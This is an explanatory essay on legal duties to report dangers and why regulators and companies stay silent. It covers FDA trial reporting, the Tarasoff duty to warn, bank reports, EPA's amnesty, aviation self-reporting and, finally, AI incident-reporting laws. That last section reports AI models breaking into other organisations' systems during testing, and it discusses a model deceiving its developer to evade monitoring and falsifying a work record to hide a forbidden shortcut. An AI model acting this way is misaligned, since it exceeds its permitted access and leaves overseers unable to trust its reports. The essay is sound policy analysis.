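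In 2024 the FDA would not promise 250 pre-notices a year. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering more than 3,000 trials. The reminders were gentler than pre-notices and went to sponsors who appeared to be late, so the agency presumably avoided most of the checking by hand. This suggests that the agency could have done far more than it had.

Sponsors resolved all of the first five formal notices, so the FDA can fairly reply that it has never needed a fine. That is a good defence of how it handled those five, but not of its inaction towards the thousands of sponsors who never got a letter. A sponsor who knows how unlikely a letter is can safely wait for one before complying.

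Difficulty of proof is a better excuse for the State Bar, which needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the FDA's. When a client takes the money and stops cooperating, the Bar loses a witness, but it can still check the lawyer's bank records. In another lawyer's case, the auditor found that the Bar had closed several complaints about unpaid settlements before it looked at his bank records, which showed that he had misappropriated nearly $41,000. In February 2022 the Bar told its staff that a client's withdrawal is not enough by itself to close a case. Difficulty of proof is almost no excuse for NHTSA, because its officials in 2007 were deciding whether to look for proof.

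Of the reasons for inaction, priorities are the hardest for an outsider to assess. The FDA puts trials of unapproved products and repeat offenders first, reasoning that doctors can already read its reviews and labels for approved products. That order seems sensible, but it doesn't explain why the agency went only a little way down its list. Any sensible ranking should have put a lawyer with about 120 complaints over clients' money near the top of the State Bar's list.

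The Bar's recorded reasons also did not show whether its staff had handled a complaint honestly. John Noonen, one of its investigators, worked on two complaints against Girardi. Noonen's daughter had worked for Girardi's firm, and the firm had handled a legal matter for Noonen. The Bar closed both complaints for insufficient evidence, the same reason it gave for dozens of others.

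## The case for leaving reporting to judgement

Many lawyers and therapists believe that imposing stricter duties in response to silent professionals and idle regulators would make things worse. If professionals have to report what they hear, people may stop telling them things. Experience in banking also suggests that a bank that fears punishment for missing a report may send in so many that the authorities can't pick out the important ones.

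### What a duty to report could cost

The argument from confidentiality has four steps:

1. People reveal dangerous plans only to someone they trust to keep quiet.
2. A professional who hears about such a plan can often talk the person out of it.
3. Compulsory reporting destroys the trust, so people stay away or hold back.
4. The lost chances to dissuade people then cause more harm than the reports prevent.

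FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers' Competing Obligations* describes the lawyers' version of the argument, in which people who can't rely on secrecy hesitate to seek legal advice and then break laws they would have obeyed if a lawyer had explained them.

The last step doesn't follow from the others, because it depends on how many people would stop confiding. Suppose that 100 people are planning something dangerous, that 60 of them would confide in a professional who keeps secrets, and that the professional would dissuade half of those 60. Secrecy then prevents 30 harms. Suppose also that compulsory reports would stop 80% of the plans that professionals hear about. Reporting would prevent only 24 harms if 30 people still confided, but 40 if 50 did. On these invented figures, a duty to report does more good than secrecy unless it deters more than three in eight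 of those who would otherwise confide.

Permitting professionals to report might work better than requiring or forbidding it, since they can ignore idle talk and speak up about a real danger. But this assumes that professionals judge well, and clients can choose their professional. According to FindLaw, supporters of a wider permission for lawyers pointed out that worried clients could look for a lawyer who puts loyalty first. The clients with the most dangerous plans have the most reason to do so.

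### Tatiana Tarasoff and the duty to warn

Therapists provide the best test of the argument, because American states changed the rules for them at different times, starting with the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976).

In August 1969, according to the parents who brought the case, a student named Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, who was spending the summer in Brazil. The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a hospital. They detained him, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered staff to take no further steps to detain Poddar and to destroy Moore's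 letter to the police and his therapy notes. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her on 27 October.

The court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they conclude, or by their profession's standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the facts, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. Psychiatrists objected that they predict violence badly and usually overpredict it. The court replied that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that others might save. But it didn't want therapists to report threats routinely, and told them to protect the patient's privacy as far as they could.

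This trigger depends on judgement, but the duty is to protect a person, not to inform a regulator. Victims' families can sue over breaches, but this report does not count lawsuits as enforcement. Still, a patient who is afraid of exposure probably doesn't care who would punish the therapist for keeping quiet.

Justice Clark's dissent sets out the confidentiality argument carefully. Without a promise of secrecy, he wrote, potentially violent people would avoid treatment, those who came would hold back, and a therapist who broke a confidence would lose the trust that makes treatment work. Very few patients who make threats carry them out, but therapists who can't tell which ones will, and could be sued for guessing wrong, would warn about or commit too many patients. Clark predicted "a net increase in violence".

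The facts of the Tarasoff case are consistent with both sides' arguments. Poddar broke off contact with his therapist about two months before the killing, around the time the police detained him. Clark would have expected this, although a single case can't show that the report drove Poddar away. But the report had gone only to the police, and a warning to Tarasoff might have saved her.

*The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) counts 33 states that required therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 11 that only permitted a warning, and six that gave no guidance. A 2002 survey had put the figures at 27, nine and 13, mainly because it left out states whose courts had said only that they would recognise a duty if the right case arose. Where the law only permits a warning, a victim may still sue a therapist who stays silent. In a state with no guidance, the therapist risks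 a lawsuit from the victim for staying silent and one from the patient for speaking.

### Did the duty to warn cost lives?

The economist Griffin Edwards used these differences to test Clark's prediction. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), he estimates that laws requiring a warning raised the homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people a year. His doctoral thesis, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), contains an earlier version with fuller tables.

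Edwards compared each state's homicide rate before and after its law changed, using the other states to allow for national trends between 1981 and 2003. He also adjusted for unemployment, police spending, alcohol taxes and other factors. In the thesis, he estimated that the homicide rate rose by about 4.6% to 6%, depending on whether the year of the change is included, and that the rate of killings by people other than strangers rose by roughly 10% to 13%. The larger effect makes sense, since most states require a warning only when the therapist can identify the intended victim.

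He found no significant effect where therapists were only permitted to warn, and recommended that states switch to a permission or to no duty at all. But few states had permissions, so his estimate of their effect is very imprecise. It is compatible with anything from a 10% fall in homicides to an 11% rise, which includes the 5% rise he found where warnings were compulsory. The study is some evidence that a duty to warn did harm, but very little evidence that a permission did less harm.

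The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar, a 5% rise in all homicides would mean that the change in therapists' duties led such people to commit about 50% more homicides. Edwards can reply that the law also affects people it deters from treatment, which would make the group larger, but the effect would still be surprisingly big.

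In the four states where courts had only hinted at a duty, killings by people other than strangers fell by about 16%, according to the thesis. A hint from a court should have little effect on killings, so the method may be picking up other differences between states. Many of the laws date from the late 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up killings in some cities, and Edwards had only patchy data on crack.

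He did check whether the laws "predicted" car theft, larceny and robbery, which therapists' warnings shouldn't affect, and they mostly didn't. A similar check on manslaughter is less reassuring, because nearly all the estimates in one of the thesis's manslaughter tables are identical to those in its main homicide table, which looks like a copying error.

Edwards did not observe any therapy either, and relied on surveys for the claim that patients had become more guarded. A quarter of therapists reported this in a survey published in 1978, and 60% did in one from 1993. He warned that therapists might exaggerate the harm because the duty exposes them to lawsuits. The effect on the relationship also seems to depend on how the therapist gives the warning. In research that Johnson and colleagues review, therapists said that warnings did not harm the relationship, or even helped it, if they had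 talked to the patient first. Warnings given without that talk damaged it.

Edwards's results are a good reason not to dismiss Clark's prediction, but they don't establish it. The 5% estimate is disputed, and it is for people in psychological distress talking to someone trained to treat them.

### What clients believe about their lawyers

In 1989, the professor Fred Zacharias tested the lawyers' argument that confidentiality rules make clients candid by surveying lawyers and clients in Tompkins County, New York. The clients knew little about the rules. Nearly three quarters said their first lawyer hadn't told them about confidentiality, and about 42% thought it was absolute. Of the lawyers who replied, 72% told clients that everything was confidential without mentioning exceptions, according to Simon (2017), in *Attorney-Client Confidentiality*.

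*Fred Zacharias's Skeptical Moralism* (Luban, 2011) summarises Zacharias's results as showing that clients confided in lawyers because they trusted them as professionals, not because of the confidentiality rules. If so, a new exception would change little. But Zacharias himself thought his results could be reconciled with the usual theory, and they come from one county, where only 63 of 145 lawyers replied. The behaviour of clients who didn't know about the existing exceptions is also a poor guide to how people would behave after a well-publicised new duty to report. Most clients presumably had no dangerous plan to hide, so their candour is weak evidence about the few who do.

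Simon doubts that lawyers can do much to dissuade clients anyway. A client who means to obey the law needs no promise of secrecy before asking what it requires. A lawyer can tell a client who might break the law about the penalties, but they will deter the client only if they are worse than the client had feared. After that, the lawyer can only appeal to the client's conscience, because secrecy rules out the most powerful threat, which is disclosure.

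He also points out that the profession's own rules fit its theory badly. If secrecy were the best way to prevent harm, lawyers should guard it most closely when lives are at stake, but the rules relax it in those cases. Legislators have been sceptical of the theory too. Most states require therapists to report child abuse, even though therapists are better trained than lawyers to talk someone out of committing it.

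### Banks that report too much

Banks must report customers they suspect of crimes such as money laundering. In the United States they send suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. The number of these reports rose from about 840,000 in 2014 to more than 1.1 million in 2019 (Gao et al., 2022). Banks could have been watching their customers more carefully, or they could have been filing defensively, reporting harmless transactions so that nobody could accuse them of missing a criminal one.

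In Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a formal model explains how heavy fines can produce defensive filing and how "more reports can mean less information". An invented bank illustrates the mechanism. A report costs it $1,000 in staff time, and it pays a fine for every launderer it fails to report. It therefore files whenever

chance of laundering × fine > $1,000

Suppose the bank has 100 transactions with a 50% chance of being money laundering, 900 with a 5% chance and 9,000 with a 0.1% chance. The authorities have time to investigate 100 reports and can't tell a strong one from a weak one.

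| | $10,000 fine | $100,000 fine | $2 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank files if the chance exceeds | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Reports filed | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Launderers among them | 50 | 95 | 104 |
| Launderers the authorities catch | 50 | 9 or 10 | 1 |

Raising the fine brings in reports on twice as many launderers, but the authorities catch almost none of them.

This result holds only if the authorities cannot sort the reports by strength. If the bank said how strong its suspicion was, or if software ranked the reports reliably, investigators would check the strongest 100 and catch about 50 launderers whatever the fine. They would also have the other reports on file if one of those customers came up again. Honest ranking is hard to get, however, because a bank that files only to protect itself has no reason to admit it.

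The evidence from real banks is mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports had become more numerous and less informative in most countries because banks feared sanctions. In the Netherlands, the number fell and the quality improved, which the paper attributed to Dutch legal institutions and culture. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, especially if the authorities followed up with an intervention. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can criticise a bank for poor reports as well as missing ones, while a fine for missing reports only encourages more filing.

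The need to avoid flooding regulators with reports is a poor argument for discretion in particular. Unger and van Waarden describe how American and European governments moved from fixed rules towards letting banks assess the risk themselves, to cut the number of reports. This didn't reduce the banks' fear of sanctions, so in most countries they filed more. A bank with discretion can't know in advance which of its judgements an official will later call unreasonable, but it can avoid that risk by reporting everything. A bank that only has to report a fixed list of events gains nothing by reporting others.

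### What is left of the argument for companies

A manufacturer that has to report its own product is not betraying a confidence. The heater company learned about the valve from a test, without any customer having to confide in it. The duty also doesn't remove a chance to dissuade someone else from causing harm, since the company itself is selling the heater.

The company could still confide in its lawyer if it had a duty to report. As Simon explains, attorney-client privilege protects what a client says to a lawyer, not the underlying facts, so the company could have to report the test while its conversations about it stayed secret. The duty would also help a lawyer who wanted the company to report. Simon thinks the case for strict confidentiality is weaker for organisations than for individuals, and notes that most businesses already have to disclose a great deal about their taxes, workplaces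 and effects on the environment.

Company lawyers tend to disagree. In a survey published by NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, 88.5% of 364 corporate lawyers said that their clients' senior employees knew of or relied on the privilege when consulting them. The association has an interest in protecting the privilege, and the answers are the lawyers' impressions of their clients. Even if the answers are accurate, they are evidence for keeping legal advice secret, not for letting a company decide whether to report a fire hazard.

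Two parts of the confidentiality argument also apply to companies. First, some companies hear their customers' secrets, and there have been calls to extend *Tarasoff* to the makers of chatbots. Second, employees need to be frank with each other. If every worried email might end up with a regulator, engineers may write fewer of them, and a company that must report bad test results may prefer not to run the test. The CPSC can hold a company responsible for what reasonable care would have uncovered, but it will struggle to prove what a test would have shown if nobody ran it.

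Vague triggers with heavy penalties could also still flood regulators with reports. Narrow triggers mostly avoid this. If companies must report only deaths at work, for example, the number of deaths limits the number of required reports. A broader duty need not flood regulators either. California's new rule on lawyers reporting other lawyers produced only a few hundred extra complaints in its first months.

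The worry about volume is still real, since the road safety agency missed the significance of a crash report that pointed to General Motors' ignition switches. But that report was in the agency's files when congressional investigators looked in 2014. EPA could not have found DuPont's blood tests on pregnant workers by sorting its reports better, because DuPont had not reported them.

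## When reporting costs less than silence

A company in DuPont's position may keep quiet because it expects to lose less by silence than by reporting. If it cares only about money, it reports when

cost of reporting < chance that the regulator finds and punishes the silence × penalty

Suppose reporting the valve would cost the heater company $5 million in repairs and lost sales. The penalty for silence is $17 million, about the most the CPSC can collect for a related series of violations, and the company estimates a 5% chance of paying it. The expected penalty is then $0.85 million, so staying silent saves the company more than $4 million on average.

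Even 5% may be too high, because the regulator has to discover the silence and then pursue it (the last two terms in the formula for expected cases). If it discovers 5% of failures to report and pursues a tenth of those, the average cost of silence falls to $85,000.

There are three ways to make reporting the cheaper choice.

| | Cost of reporting | Chance of punishment | Penalty | Average cost of silence |
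|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 million | 5% | $17 million | $0.85 million |
| Raise the chance | $5 million | 30% | $17 million | $5.1 million |
| Raise the penalty | $5 million | 5% | $105 million | $5.25 million |
| Lower the cost of reporting | $0.8 million | 5% | $17 million | $0.85 million |

The calculation slightly understates the cost of silence, because a regulator that discovers the valve will also make the company repair the heaters. If the company includes those repairs, silence costs 5% of $22 million, or $1.1 million, and a 23% chance of punishment would be enough.

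Higher maximum penalties also have less effect than they seem to, because a company considers what it is likely to pay rather than the legal maximum. DuPont, for example, paid only a small fraction of EPA's theoretical maximum.

A lawyer who is permitted but not required to report faces no penalty for staying silent. If the lawyer thinks only about money, they will never report when doing so might lose them a client. The result is nearly the same for an auditor who has a duty to decide whether to report and has followed the required steps.

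The company's estimate of the chance of punishment can also change. Before any fires, it may put the chance at 5%. After a fire, a lawsuit and a dozen complaints, it may put the chance at 30%, and reporting then costs less than silence. A company that reports only when reporting costs less will therefore often report late, after people have been hurt. Peloton's late report fits this pattern, although slowness would also explain it.

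By then, however, a report is evidence of the delay. If the company expects a $10 million penalty for reporting late, reporting costs it $15 million in total. The chance of being punished for silence then has to reach about 68% before reporting is cheaper than staying silent.

### A lower price for owning up

Lower penalties for companies that report their own violations would encourage reporting. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that such reductions need not weaken deterrence, even though they sound like a reward for breaking the law.

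In their model, people decide whether to do something harmful that benefits them, and an authority examines a random share of the population and fines the violators it finds. Suppose it examines 5% of 1,000 firms, always recognises a violation and fines each violator $17 million. A violation then costs a firm $0.85 million on average. If 100 firms gain more than that from a violation and commit one, the authority examines 50 firms, catches about five violators and collects about $85 million.

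The authority now offers to charge $0.85 million, or a dollar less, to any firm that reports its own violation. The same 100 firms commit the violation, because it costs them as much on average as before, and all 100 report it. The authority still collects $85 million, but it has to examine only 5% of the other 900 firms, or 45 instead of 50. All 45 are innocent, but the authority must keep examining firms because none would report and pay if silence carried no risk.

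The saving is modest when there are few violators. In the model, reporting also replaces a gamble with a certain bill, which benefits firms that dislike risk, and it lets the authority threaten prison without often having to use it. Examiners' mistakes strengthen the case for reporting, because an authority that misses some culprits must examine more firms to deter the rest, and so gains more from each firm it can skip.

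Kaplow and Shavell find that when there are several kinds of violation, the authority should still examine firms that confess to minor ones, though less often than firms that confess to nothing. Otherwise the heater company could confess to a misprinted label to avoid an examination that might reveal the problem with the valve.

When the violation is a failure to report a danger, a discount on the fine is more useful for companies that are already late. A company that reports the valve on time owes no fine for failing to report, so there is nothing to discount. Reporting still costs it $5 million in repairs and lost sales, which the regulator can't waive.

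In the model, the harm has already happened when anyone confesses, so a confession saves only the authority's effort. An early report about a valve can also prevent fires, which might justify a bigger discount than the one in the model. However, companies might then take more care to confess than to report on time.

### EPA's amnesty for old studies

In the early 1990s EPA tried something similar with chemical companies that had failed to report studies under section 8(e). According to EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), companies had complained that the agency's very high penalties discouraged them from reviewing and reporting their old studies. EPA rejected another complaint, that it had changed its interpretation of the law, but offered the companies a one-time deal.

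A company that signed up had to search its files and submit whatever it should already have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. In return, EPA waived further civil penalties for reporting those studies late. EPA also announced that it would actively pursue violations by companies that stayed out, which made silence look riskier. A company that joined but held back a reportable study still faced the ordinary penalties for that study.

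The first version of EPA's audit program required companies to agree that each study they submitted was a violation. Less than three months later, after letters from the industry, EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991) let companies neither admit nor deny this. An admission would presumably have helped anyone suing them. EPA also extended the deadlines and agreed to treat all of a company's submissions as a single earlier violation when setting future penalties.

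These terms made it cheap to send in doubtful studies. A company that saw more than a 6% chance of a $100,000 penalty for withholding a study could expect to save money by paying the $6,000. After 167 ordinary studies it reached the $1 million cap and paid nothing for any more. EPA wrote that it did not want companies to see a "data dump" as their best strategy. It promised a guide based on about 150 of its earlier reviews of submissions and offered to judge some test cases from the industry.

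By the time the amnesty's phase for toxicology studies ended in October 1992, about 125 companies had submitted thousands of studies, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson, 1994). EPA's *Basic Information* puts all section 8(e) submissions from 1977 to September 2006 at about 16,500. That total probably includes the amnesty submissions. If so, companies sent in a substantial part of three decades' reports in less than two years.

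It is harder to say why companies had withheld the studies. Fear of penalties is one explanation, and the response to low, fixed penalties supports it. But EPA had also found that companies wrongly discounted serious results, such as tumours in animals, after weighing them against other evidence. Hathaway and colleagues, lawyers at a firm with an environmental practice, wrote that the programme arose because EPA and the industry lacked a common understanding of what had to be reported. The amnesty reduced the penalties and clarified the rules at the same time, so its results can't separate the two effects. They also don't show how many of the studies were important.

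EPA planned a second phase for information about chemicals released into the environment. Companies raised so many questions about what they had to report that EPA withdrew its guidance, and in 1994 it was still working on a replacement. The lack of guidance later weakened EPA's charge over DuPont's tap-water results.

DuPont didn't submit its blood tests on pregnant workers under the amnesty either. The fine for submitting them would have been a trivial $15,000 or less, but the amnesty wouldn't have protected the company from questions that employees and neighbours might then have asked about PFOA.

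### Inspections and confessions

In 1995 EPA adopted a permanent policy for companies that find their own environmental violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. EPA waives the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness and generally doesn't recommend prosecuting the company, though it may still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm or an imminent and substantial danger, so a company with the chemical equivalent of the leaking valve might not qualify.

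Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions: Self-Policing in the Shadow of the Regulator*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under this policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Both results fit the cost condition, since enforcement raises the perceived chance of punishment and immunity lowers the cost of reporting. But regulators don't choose whom to inspect at random, so inspected facilities may have had more violations to disclose. Inspections may also teach managers to recognise violations.

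*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators also shifted inspections and other enforcement away from companies that had reported themselves. This is a further reward for reporting, and a dishonest company might disclose trivial violations to get it. But the companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves then improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that regulators were right to trust them. Some companies might not deserve that trust if disclosure became a routine way to avoid inspections.

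### Employees who might report

A company's chance of getting caught depends partly on whether its staff report it. If five people at the heater company know about the valve, and each independently has a 7% chance of telling the CPSC, there is a 30% chance that at least one of them will. If the CPSC always acted on such a report, that would be enough to make reporting cheaper than silence for the company, even without more inspectors or a higher fine.

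In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel tested what might make employees more willing to report illegal conduct at work. In experimental surveys, a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees considered imagined cases under different legal rules, including a duty to report, a fine for failing to report, protection from retaliation, and cash rewards.

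The best incentive depended on how the employees felt about the misconduct. When it offended them morally, a reward was unnecessary and sometimes made them less willing to report, perhaps because it made a matter of conscience look like a way to earn money. When they had little moral objection, the reward and its size mattered more. Offering the same reward for every kind of report could therefore discourage some of the people most inclined to report the worst dangers.

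These were survey answers, and people probably overstate their willingness to report when their jobs are not at risk. That matters more for predicting how many employees would report in real life than for comparing the incentives.

### Pilots and the ten-day rule

American aviation has done the most to reduce the drawbacks of reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

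The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA within ten days also gets protection if the FAA learns of it some other way. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension. The protection has several exclusions:

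- deliberate violations
- accidents and criminal offences, which NASA refers to the authorities with the names attached
- events that show the pilot was unqualified or not competent to fly
- pilots whom the FAA has found to have broken a rule in the previous five years

Filing a report with NASA takes a pilot a few minutes and removes most of the penalty for a mistake, so it is worth doing even if the chance of discovery is tiny. NASA has received more than two million reports. They are a poor measure of how often mistakes happen, because pilots have the most reason to file when they think a controller noticed. But they include near misses that would otherwise have left little trace.

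In one FAA scheme, a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews reports from airline employees. The FAA normally deals with accepted reports through training or correction. The scheme excludes crimes, drug and alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety. In another scheme, an airline can avoid a civil penalty by disclosing an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stopping it immediately and agreeing on a lasting solution.

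The airlines' scheme can go wrong, as it did with Southwest Airlines. In March 2007 Southwest told the FAA that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for fuselage cracks. The scheme required the airline to stop, but Southwest kept flying the planes for more than a week, with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty in 2008, after two of its inspectors had complained to Congress, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

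### What the condition leaves out

Many companies report even when silence would probably cost them less. One company answering EPA's survey of users of its disclosure policy said there was a "good chance we would not be caught if we did not report". It reported anyway because it wanted to comply and correct past errors, but said that reporting might have been too expensive without a certain reduction in the fine.

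Habit probably explains more reports than conscience does. Sponsors post the results of most clinical trials covered by the US reporting duty, and medical device manufacturers send most of their reports on time, although the FDA hardly ever punishes those who don't. Large firms in these industries have staff whose job is to file such reports, and they don't calculate the chance of a fine each time. But both duties have fairly clear triggers and apply often enough for a routine to develop. A heater company that discovers one dangerous valve in ten years has no such routine.

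The condition also assumes that somebody at the company knows enough to make the calculation. One engineer may know that the valve leaks, another that the casing can burn, and a customer-service clerk that two buyers have complained of a smell of gas. In an example from Hathaway and colleagues, a toxicologist cleaning out files finds an old memo about a chemical's severe health effects, and the information may become reportable from that day. If nobody knows enough to consider reporting, a larger penalty can't change the decision, though it may persuade the company to set up a system for bringing such information together.

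Some companies may prefer not to know what harm they might do. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that environmental laws do not require companies to assess this harm, and penalise them with more regulation when they do. Without a duty to test, strict enforcement of a reporting duty can discourage testing further. If a test of the valve has a 10% chance of a bad result, then on the earlier figures its expected cost is $85,000 for a company that would keep quiet about a bad result and $500,000 for one that would have to report it.

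Lawsuits can push a company toward reporting or toward silence. A company can report to the CPSC without admitting that its product is defective, but if a recall follows, injured customers learn whom to sue and their lawyers learn where to start looking for documents. A company whose products have already caused fires may fear those lawsuits more than any fine, and the regulator can't protect it from them by lowering the penalty.

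Concealment can cost far more if it comes out later. If it would add $50 million in damages, bringing the heater company's bill to $72 million, then a 5% chance of discovery gives silence an expected cost of $3.6 million. At a 7% chance, reporting is cheaper. Fear of lawsuits is therefore a good reason to report the valve before anyone is hurt, but it can become a reason to stay silent after the first fire.

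## What AI developers must now report, and what is left to their judgement

Companies that train advanced AI models learn of dangers from their own tests before any regulator does. California has required them to report some incidents to the state since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act has imposed a similar duty since August 2025. New York and Illinois have also passed laws, but neither law had taken effect by early December 2026.

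In 2026 it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into other organisations' computer systems while the companies were testing the models. Of the two laws in force, California's probably didn't require a report on any of these incidents, and it is uncertain how many the EU's covered.

### Deadlines and penalties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These "frontier developers" must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the state can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law without risking a penalty under it.

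New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with a law that takes effect on the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but its main duties, apparently including incident reports, begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

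Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. Their providers must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, this means reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15.

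Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply to a product, its maker must report serious incidents to a national authority. Article 73 did not apply to the break-ins of 2026 because they involved models under test, not products of this kind.

| Law | In force | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
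| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
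| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
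| EU AI Act, Article 73 | With the high-risk rules | 15 days at most, less for the gravest incidents | National market surveillance authority | Set by each country |

The American maximum penalties are small for companies of this size, even the higher ones that eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported for New York and Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI* reported for Illinois. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would risk up to $1.5 billion in the EU and $1 million in California. If it cared only about money and expected a report to cost more than $1 million, it would not report in California even if it were certain to pay the maximum for that one violation. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

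New York's 72-hour deadline may also be looser than it looks. Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that it runs from the company's "determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred. If the final text works that way, a company could spend a month deciding whether an incident qualifies without missing the deadline. The CPSC, by contrast, normally allows ten working days for a manufacturer to investigate when it is unsure whether it must report.

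California's 15-day reporting period under SB 53 runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". The Act doesn't specify whether a company has discovered an incident if it knows all the facts but hasn't concluded that they amount to one. Unlike the law the CPSC enforces, it also doesn't treat a company as knowing what a careful company would have found out.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, two of which depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by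 evading human control.

The EU's list is shorter and doesn't mention catastrophe. But legislators wrote it for AI products, before they added rules for the models inside those products, so it fits the models badly.

| Trigger | Kind of rule | What the company has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53:** someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or injury results | Fixed-event | Whether the breach caused the injury |
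| **SB 53:** a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | Judgement-based | Whether the risk was foreseeable and the model's contribution material |
| **SB 53:** loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Mostly fixed-event | What "loss of control" means, since the Act doesn't define it |
| **SB 53:** a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Judgement-based | How far the risk has risen, and from what level |
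| **SB 53:** an incident involves a general-purpose model below the computing threshold | Permission | Whether to report at all |
| **EU:** a death or serious harm to health | Mostly fixed-event | Whether the AI led to it, "directly or indirectly" |
| **EU:** serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment | Judgement-based | What is serious |
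| **EU:** a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Judgement-based | Whether the law was broken |
| **EU guidelines and Code:** a serious cybersecurity breach | Judgement-based | What is serious |

New York also uses the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois modelled its core requirements on the other two states' laws.

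The fixed-event triggers in SB 53 are easy to apply, but they require a report only after someone has been hurt. If a foreign government stole the weights of OpenAI's best model, OpenAI would not have to report the theft to California under the first trigger until it led to an injury. According to the Assembly's analysis, some of these limits came from the same late amendments that cut the penalty.

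Only the fourth trigger is likely to give the state a warning before anyone is harmed, and it is the hardest to apply. Suppose a developer finds that a model has falsified a record of its own work to hide a forbidden shortcut. To decide whether to report this, the developer has to estimate the chance that the model will help cause a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths, and how much the falsified record has changed that estimate. One of its experts might think the annual chance has doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, while another thinks it was always 1 in 1,000 and the episode merely confirmed it. Chemical companies can use EPA's dose thresholds to settle such disputes, but SB 53 contains nothing comparable.

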